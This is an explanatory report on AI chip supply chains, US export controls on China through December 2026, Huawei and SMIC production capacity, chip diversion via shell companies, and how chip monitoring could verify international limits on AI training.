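# How domestic chips, smuggling and efficiency gains weaken control over AI computing power

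## AI chips, their supply chain and the controls on it

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial intelligence models. Companies train their most capable models on tens of thousands of these chips at once, and need many more to serve their users. The chips supply computing power, or compute, which researchers count in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers would go further and use control over chips to enforce international limits on AI development.

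Chips attract this attention because they are the only technical ingredient of AI that has to be manufactured. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other two ingredients, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a piece of code, but chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse buyers, inspectors can count the chips, and large clusters are easy to detect. A few firms also dominate several steps of chip production. The paper lists ways control might fail, including better algorithms and hardware, smuggling, and efforts by excluded countries to build their own supply, which the controls encourage. All of these are now under way. How much each one matters depends partly on where the supply chain has few suppliers and on what the law covers.

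### From design to server

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most widely used AI chips but owns no chip factory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at about 5.9 million chips. AMD sells a competing line, Google designs chips largely for its own data centres, and Huawei's Ascend is the best-known Chinese line. A rival can design a respectable processor, but replacing CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is harder because AI developers have written code for it for well over a decade and CUDA gets more useful work out of the same hardware.

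To make a chip, a factory coats a round silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects the circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern in, and repeats the process for each layer. This is called lithography, and light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machines direct it with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German firm Zeiss. A factory without EUV can use older deep ultraviolet machines to print a single layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning, but this is slower and each extra pass adds a chance of error.

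The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The names of process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technique, such as "7 nm" no longer correspond to any measured part of a transistor, so transistor density is a better way to compare them. Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P process, used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reaches 113 million.

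Buying the right machines does not make a factory competitive, because it also has to get enough working dies from each wafer. That share is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get bigger. If defects land at random with density *D* per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

If *D* were 0.2, for example, 45% of 400 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with only 26% of 665 mm² dies. Manufacturers can still use some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. Huawei's Ascend 950 has dies close to the smaller size, and its predecessor, the 910C, has dies close to the larger. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield. TSMC's advantage in yield comes largely from its experience in finding and removing the causes of defects, which a competitor cannot buy from a supplier.

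A fast logic die sits idle unless data reach it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data quickly through thousands of tiny wires that connect a stack of memory dies to the logic die beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Stacking is the difficult part because the manufacturer has to thin each die, run vertical connections through it and bond eight or more layers together, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

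Packaging joins the parts of a chip. Lithography limits a single die to about 850 mm², so designers put several side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the generation before Rubin, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC also leads in packaging. A packaging failure is expensive because it wastes every good die already in the package.

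Server makers then mount the finished packages on boards and add cooling and networking. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, a network connects 72 chips, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. A chokepoint is a stage so concentrated that whoever controls it controls the output. Assembly is a much weaker chokepoint than the earlier stages because a fair number of firms can do it.

Only two of the companies that hold the chokepoints, Nvidia and Micron, are American. The US government restricts the others' exports partly through diplomacy, above all with the Netherlands, and partly through its foreign direct product rules. These rules apply US export law to certain goods made in foreign factories with American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rules can cover Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory.

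### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in power for a plain count to mean a great deal. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e): a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Eight-bit numbers, or FP8, are a low-precision format that suits much AI work. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, reaches 1 PFLOP (a million billion operations) per second at FP8. The H100 reaches 1.98, so

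1 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.505 H100e

and 100,000 Ascend 950s count as roughly 50,000 H100s.

US regulations use a similar measure called total processing power (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. For the H100 that is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest product counts. The Ascend 950 has the same TPP at 4 bits as at 8 because it does 4-bit arithmetic exactly twice as fast. Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell model, has a higher TPP at 4 bits than at 8. Its 4-bit speed of 13.5 PFLOP per second gives a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times that of the H100. Epoch AI derives its H100-equivalents from TPP, so its totals can differ somewhat from totals that use 8-bit speed throughout.

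Neither measure accounts for memory. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend chips and Nvidia's published specifications for the others.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (PFLOP per second) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
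| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 0.51 | 4.0 |

The two versions of the Ascend 950 share a logic die and have the same rated computing performance, but the 950DT moves data two and a half times as fast. That speed matters less for reading a user's prompt, which is mostly arithmetic, than for writing the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20 can therefore rival the H100 at writing answers, even though its rated computing performance is a seventh as high.

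The unit also leaves out networking and software. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in practice than their H100e figures suggest, because the company's programming software is far less mature than CUDA. H100-equivalents are therefore reasonable for adding up a country's chips, but they predict a particular cluster's performance poorly.

### US controls from 2019 to 2025

The first restrictions covered equipment and named companies. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has not delivered one there. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. In 2020 it widened the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, which cut the company off from TSMC, and that December it added SMIC to the list.

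On 7 October 2022 the department moved from restricting exports to individual companies to restricting exports to all of China. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to China and for equipment that could help make advanced chips there. The chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of their connection to other chips. Nvidia reduced the connection speed and continued to sell legally in China with the resulting A800 and H800.

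The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. It dropped the connection test and relied on a TPP limit of 4,800 and a measure of performance per unit of die area. According to a law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), the package kept the China-wide licence requirement and also tightened the controls on manufacturing equipment. Nvidia responded with the H20, which, like the chip that followed the earlier limit, was weak on the regulated measure and strong on another. Its TPP of about 2,400 was well under the limit, and its memory was faster than the H100's.

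In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including HBM made in South Korea. This put pressure on Chinese chip designers as well as Chinese chip buyers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

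In April 2025 the same administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales. About three months later it reversed course and assured the company that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would also allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers.

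### The rules in force in December 2026

The basic licence requirement from 2022 and 2023 still applies, and it depends on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that, under Commerce Department guidance of 31 May 2026, a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever in the world it operates. (D:5 is the department's label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) The department reviews most applications with a presumption of denial.

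There is one significant exception. Since 15 January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review some applications for China and Macau case by case. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That admits the H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, and keeps out the B300. The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

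- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The exception covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese customer has to pass through the United States first. The government collects a 25% tariff there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had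 stopped these shipments, but the licensing policy has not changed.

The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely rather than import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for AI chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. By TPP, that equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts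 to users are exempt.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department considers these countries likely transit points for diversion, in which legally bought chips are passed on to forbidden buyers. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if the exporter files reports. The rule narrows the ways in which factories that make or package advanced chips can show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

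In September 2025 the US Department of Commerce extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of companies on the list, but it suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

Congress may soon narrow the department's discretion. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Politico. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves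 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, the measures were not yet law.

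## How control of chips could enforce an AI agreement

A government that signs an agreement to limit AI will want to know whether the other parties are keeping to it, and chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to check. They come from only a few firms, and Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable. Inspectors can find large clusters and count the chips, and whoever holds a chip can decide who uses it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Algorithms and talent meet these criteria less well. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and nobody has a good way to measure a country's research talent.

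The same paper compares chips with uranium. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material from the mine to the reactor, and inspectors could track chips in much the same way from the factory to the data centre. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear export lists has between 6 and 59. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they emit no radiation. AI developers can also publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which has no nuclear counterpart. Anyone can then run the model without having trained it, so control of chips does more to limit the training of new models than the spread of existing ones.

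### Denial, bargaining and verification

Governments can use control of chips in three ways. They can deny chips to a country that has not joined an agreement. They can bargain with it by offering chips, or permission to make them, in return for joining. Once countries have joined, they can verify compliance by counting and monitoring those countries' chips.

Denying a country chips works only while it cannot make, smuggle or rent enough for its purposes. How many are enough depends on whether the government denying them wants to stay ahead or to keep a rival permanently below some dangerous level of capability. Better algorithms threaten the second aim more, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level. They also help whoever has the most chips, so a lead in compute can still produce a lead in AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements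 About AI Development*, note that very successful denial might make an agreement unnecessary for a while. If strict export controls and excellent security around model weights preserved the American lead, the US government could control the most advanced AI through domestic law.

President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which set out how the United States would promote peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers, is an older model for bargaining. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe uses it as a precedent for how the United States and its allies might use their lead in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea in a draft treaty. Members could keep owning and making AI chips under supervision, but would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members.

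Such an offer works only if the receiving country values the chips and the supplier can withhold them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could verify a chip-sharing agreement today, but only if the supplier can tolerate some risk of misuse.

The United States has already traded access to chips, though not for an AI agreement. The research firm Rhodium Group reports that the Trump administration presented the return of H20 sales as a bargaining chip with China, and interprets the move as a sign that Chinese pressure over raw materials had worked. When the administration approved H200 sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, the Washington think tank FDD (2025) noted reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies. If China turns the chips down, the United States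 has little to bargain with.

Verification needs the consent of the inspected country, but it can cover chips from any manufacturer. Inspectors need a nearly complete inventory and some way to see what the chips are doing. Breaking the agreement must also continue to require more compute than a party could hide.

### Which kind of erosion should damage which use

These conditions suggest that Chinese factories would mainly weaken Washington's ability to deny China chips or bargain with them, because Washington cannot withhold a chip that SMIC makes for Huawei, and American chips become less valuable to China as its own output grows. If China joined an agreement and declared its factories, inspectors could count their output just as they would count TSMC's. The danger would then be that China later withdrew, since chips last only a few years but its factories could keep making new ones long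 afterward. Scher and colleagues therefore propose stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips.

A few tens of thousands of smuggled chips might add little to China's total computing power, but they should make verification disproportionately harder because inspectors would have no reliable record of where to look for them. Licensed and rented chips also weaken efforts to deny China computing power, but they leave contracts, shipping documents and customer accounts. The company renting out a chip also keeps it and can switch it off.

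Efficiency gains are likely to harm verification most because they reduce how much compute inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor will shrink at the same rate, making verification harder even if nobody buys, builds or smuggles another chip.

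Any of this could turn out to be wrong. China might declare some factories and conceal others, or smuggled chips might be too scattered to use together. The three uses also affect one another. Export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, and Scher and Thiergart point out that this reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. If denial fails today, verification could therefore be harder later.

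### The three tasks of a verification regime

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. It derives three tasks from this principle: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips.

**Stopping the misuse of monitored chips.** The difficulty is to learn what a data centre is computing without exposing its owner's secrets. One method, compute accounting, works roughly as follows:

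1. The operator declares each job and records a cryptographic commitment to its code and data. This is a short string that reveals nothing but lets the operator prove later that the files have not changed.
2. Inspectors choose some of the jobs and rerun parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
3. Power meters or devices on the network cables show how hard the chips worked in total.
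4. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that work, too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's text output but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across several groups.

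Much of this technology is not ready. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might develop and deploy monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. In the meantime, inspectors with physical access could do some of the verification, and as a last resort they could have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to remain manageable as thresholds fall, because the regime tracks each chip individually, although the cost would rise.

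**Bringing new chips under monitoring.** Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. The parties would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. This is practical because there are few suppliers, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain true for some years. Their case rests mainly on TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers. A separate Chinese supply chain would add factories inside one of the two countries with the most at stake, and the paper leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Monitoring new chips would therefore depend on China's willingness to admit inspectors.

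**Finding hidden chips.** Most existing chips would come under the agreement by being declared. If monitoring of new chips worked, the number of undeclared chips could not grow, so inspectors would need to search for them only when a country joined. The undeclared chips would include any smuggled in before then.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting secret data centres will be the first task to fail as thresholds fall. A large cluster has distinctive cooling equipment, a large power supply and many people who know about it, while a small one looks like an ordinary commercial building. Detection becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from a known starting point than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training could let many small sites work together as one large one.

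### Thresholds and measures in the main proposals

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so most draft agreements limit training compute rather than capabilities. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give a figure for the limit. Besides the treaty by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

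A threshold of *C* operations translates into a number of chips, *N*, through

*N* = *C* ÷ (*s* × *u* × *t*)

where *s* is the chip's peak speed, *u* the share of that speed achieved in practice and *t* the length of the run in seconds. The last column of the table assumes H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed for 100 days.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
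|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 120,000 |

Under the strictest ban, inspectors must thus rule out clusters a thousand times smaller than under the loosest bans. Miotti and colleagues also cap the speed of a single cluster at 10^19 operations per second, equal to about 5,000 H100s at 8-bit speeds. Aguirre sets the cap at 10^20, or about 50,000 H100s.

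Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose a low figure because they want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

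The hardware rules follow from these limits. Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Owners would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The United States and China would jointly run the governing council, each with a veto.

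The draft also bans some research into better algorithms and chips, because a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training gets more efficient. Inspectors would then have to monitor researchers as well as hardware, a problem that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores.

The other four proposals, which include *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* by Wasil and colleagues (2024), concentrate on how to check a rule and leave its threshold open. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

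- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer could in principle reveal a violation by itself. The design covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. This suits a ban at 10^27 FLOP but not one at 10^24, which a developer could break with little more than a hundred chips. Harack and colleagues plan for smaller sites, assuming that developers will be able to split training among many data centres with little loss and that algorithms may improve rapidly. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could combine clusters of about 5,000 chips for a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

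Most of the proposals use similar measures to monitor known chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading, and the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no measures for finding hidden facilities. The proposals are therefore weakest against smuggling and efficiency gains, which may be the main threats to verification.

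### Do export controls make an agreement less likely?

The United States designed its export controls to slow China, and they may not help bring China into an agreement. Denying China chips gives it a stronger incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a supply chain would reduce both interdependence and the ability to govern AI through compute. After years of restrictions, China may also distrust verification tools, suspecting that an American chip with a monitoring feature has hidden functions. Harack and colleagues concede that proving otherwise may be extremely difficult. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises Washington's frequent changes of policy, which leave even its partners unable to plan. These changes also give China less reason to trust an offer of chips.

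Supporters of the controls reply that a country gives up its advantage as part of a treaty, not before the talks begin. China would have little reason to accept a pause if it had equal access to chips and expected to win the race. On this view, the controls need only put China at a disadvantage, even if some chips get through. Sanders, an expert quoted in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, says the controls still impose "a large differential cost" despite the current level of smuggling.

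Export controls could also serve as a trial for the tools that an agreement would need, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes. One such tool is a location check that measures how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers, since a distant chip cannot respond as fast as a nearby one. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some country-wide bans. That would give China something in return for accepting inspection.

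The reply about leverage is plausible but untested. In public accounts of the H20 and H200 decisions, the United States asked for money or relief from Chinese pressure, not for limits on AI development. The threat to withhold chips also loses force as Chinese companies find other sources. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay from the University of California San Diego, similarly argues that the United States and China can still agree on AI safety because only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier, most of them with ties to the state, but that agreement will become harder as commercial networks grow.

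## What SMIC's factories and Huawei's chip designs can deliver

SMIC and Huawei are the most important of those other sources. Huawei designs the most widely used Chinese AI chips and increasingly relies on SMIC for their logic dies. Neither company can buy an EUV machine. They can probably still make enough logic dies for millions of AI chips a year, but each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Until 2030, Huawei plans to improve its chips mostly by putting more silicon into each package.

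### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

*R* = *k* × λ ÷ *NA*

*R* is half the distance at which parallel lines can repeat, λ is the wavelength of the light, and *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor *k* depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet machines use 193 nm light and have an *NA* of 1.35, so *R* is at least 36 nm and lines must be spaced to repeat no more often than every 72 nm. The finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip repeat about every 40 nm.

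Factories get around this limit in two ways. They can split the pattern between two masks, print and etch every other line, then coat the wafer again and print the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres. Or they can print lines at twice the final spacing, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. This avoids the alignment problem but produces only regular stripes, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

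TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with these methods in 2018, before it adopted EUV, so SMIC can follow a proven route. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which ASML could still sell to China at the time, can make 7 nm-class chips. They thought the machines could probably make more advanced chips too, but with slower production and lower yields.

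Each extra patterning pass adds considerable time because it needs its own coating, exposure, etching and cleaning. JP Morgan analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months for the equivalent at TSMC. Multipatterning probably does not explain the whole difference, since TSMC has used it too. A long cycle also slows learning, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has reduced defects.

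SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, has about half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser than N+3. SMIC could add more patterning passes, but output would fall and costs would rise. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process for 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one for 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

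A Chinese EUV machine would change this, but Epoch AI thinks one is unlikely before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first research machines, in 2006, to volume production. Chinese engineers already know that the design works, but SMIC would still have to learn to get good yields from the new machines.

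### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Epoch AI shows how much smaller dies help by starting from the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm², and assuming that 70% of its dies work. The yield formula *Y* = e^(−*DA*) then gives the density of defects:

*D* = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 per cm²

The same density implies much lower yields for AI chips:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Share without a defect |
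|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% |

A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring waste at the edge, it holds 176 Ascend 950 dies, of which 62 would work, or 106 of the larger Ascend 910C dies, of which 19 would work. Each package contains two dies, so one wafer would supply about 31 Ascend 950s but only 9 Ascend 910Cs. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C, measured in H100-equivalents, but a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs.

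The 70% is an assumption, and nobody outside SMIC and Huawei appears to have a reliable figure. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield also depends on die size, so it is hard to infer the defect rate from these figures alone. A 50% yield would mean 0.17 defects per cm² for 400 mm² dies and 0.10 for 665 mm² dies. Real defects also tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than the formula predicts. But the case for smaller dies does not depend on the exact number, and it gets stronger as defects become more common.

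### How many wafers SMIC can spare

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by about a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for processes of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000. The same article mentions a target of half a million by 2030.

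Huawei would need little of this capacity. It reportedly planned to make 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR in 2026. At 31 chips per wafer, that takes about 2,000 wafers a month, or 3% of the higher capacity estimate for 2026 and 10% of the 20,000 implied by SMIC's target. If only 12% of the dies worked, Huawei would need about 6,000 wafers a month. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues likewise expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of that year, and thought a single-digit percentage of it could supply more than a million Ascend dies.

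SMIC has so far used most of its advanced capacity for products other than AI chips, because small phone processors yield better and earn more. Huawei and SMIC could quickly shift some of that capacity to AI chips. TSMC can still make processors for other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, so China would not run short of phones.

Huawei nevertheless cannot meet demand, as it admitted in September, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). It also raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The bottleneck is more likely to be high-bandwidth memory than SMIC's wafer output, since the wafer calculation leaves SMIC with ample spare capacity even at poor yields.

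Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Chinese companies have often bought equipment before controls took effect, because Washington signals new rules in advance and Japan and the Netherlands follow months later or not at all. Huawei has also set up an equipment company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools. Patel and colleagues cite reports that the new factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that two of them were still not fully operational in 2026 and that their ownership is unclear. Unclear ownership would also matter under an AI agreement, because inspectors would have to find every advanced factory, not just SMIC's.

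Other chip designers should benefit as Huawei moves production to its own factories. SMIC can then make more chips for Cambricon, whose processors are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own designs. But all these companies compete for the same scarce memory, so having more designers may not increase total chip output.

### How dies from TSMC reached Huawei

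Chinese AI chips looked more domestic in 2024 and 2025 than they were. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but a Chinese company called Sophgo could still order chips there. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company through which Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024. Analysts later took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that its logic die matched the one TSMC was making for Sophgo. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to authorities. It says it followed all the rules, but as of July 2025 it faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

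Estimates of the number of dies range from over 2 million (Blablová and Rahman) to over 2.9 million (Patel and colleagues). Each 910C uses two, so the higher figure would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. A teardown of the 910C also found TSMC logic and Korean memory. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI also models Huawei using up its foreign stockpile this year. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, so it is a better guide to what China can make by itself.

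Sophgo may not have been the only intermediary. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei also used shell companies to get TSMC to make network switches and a server processor, which used a 5 nm process that SMIC could not match. Each such order frees capacity at SMIC for AI chips. The Sophgo case also shows a weakness in any system that tracks chips from the factory. TSMC shipped the dies as a declared product for a named customer, so inspectors would have had to follow them past the first buyer to detect the diversion.

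Access to TSMC also made a large difference to other Chinese designers. In 2022 Biren announced the BR100, with a 16-bit speed of 1,024 trillion operations per second, slightly faster than the H100. Biren depended on TSMC to make the chip, and after the export restrictions Biren never produced it in large quantities. China's weakness in AI chips therefore lies more in manufacturing than in design.

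### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

The table gives each chip's speed in its fastest floating-point format and derives its H100-equivalents from total processing power.

| Chip | Peak speed (PFLOP per second) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.98 at 8 bits | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.75 at 16 bits | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |
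| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 13.5 at 4 bits | 3.4 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | 2.0 at 4 bits | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 2.0 at 4 bits | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 |

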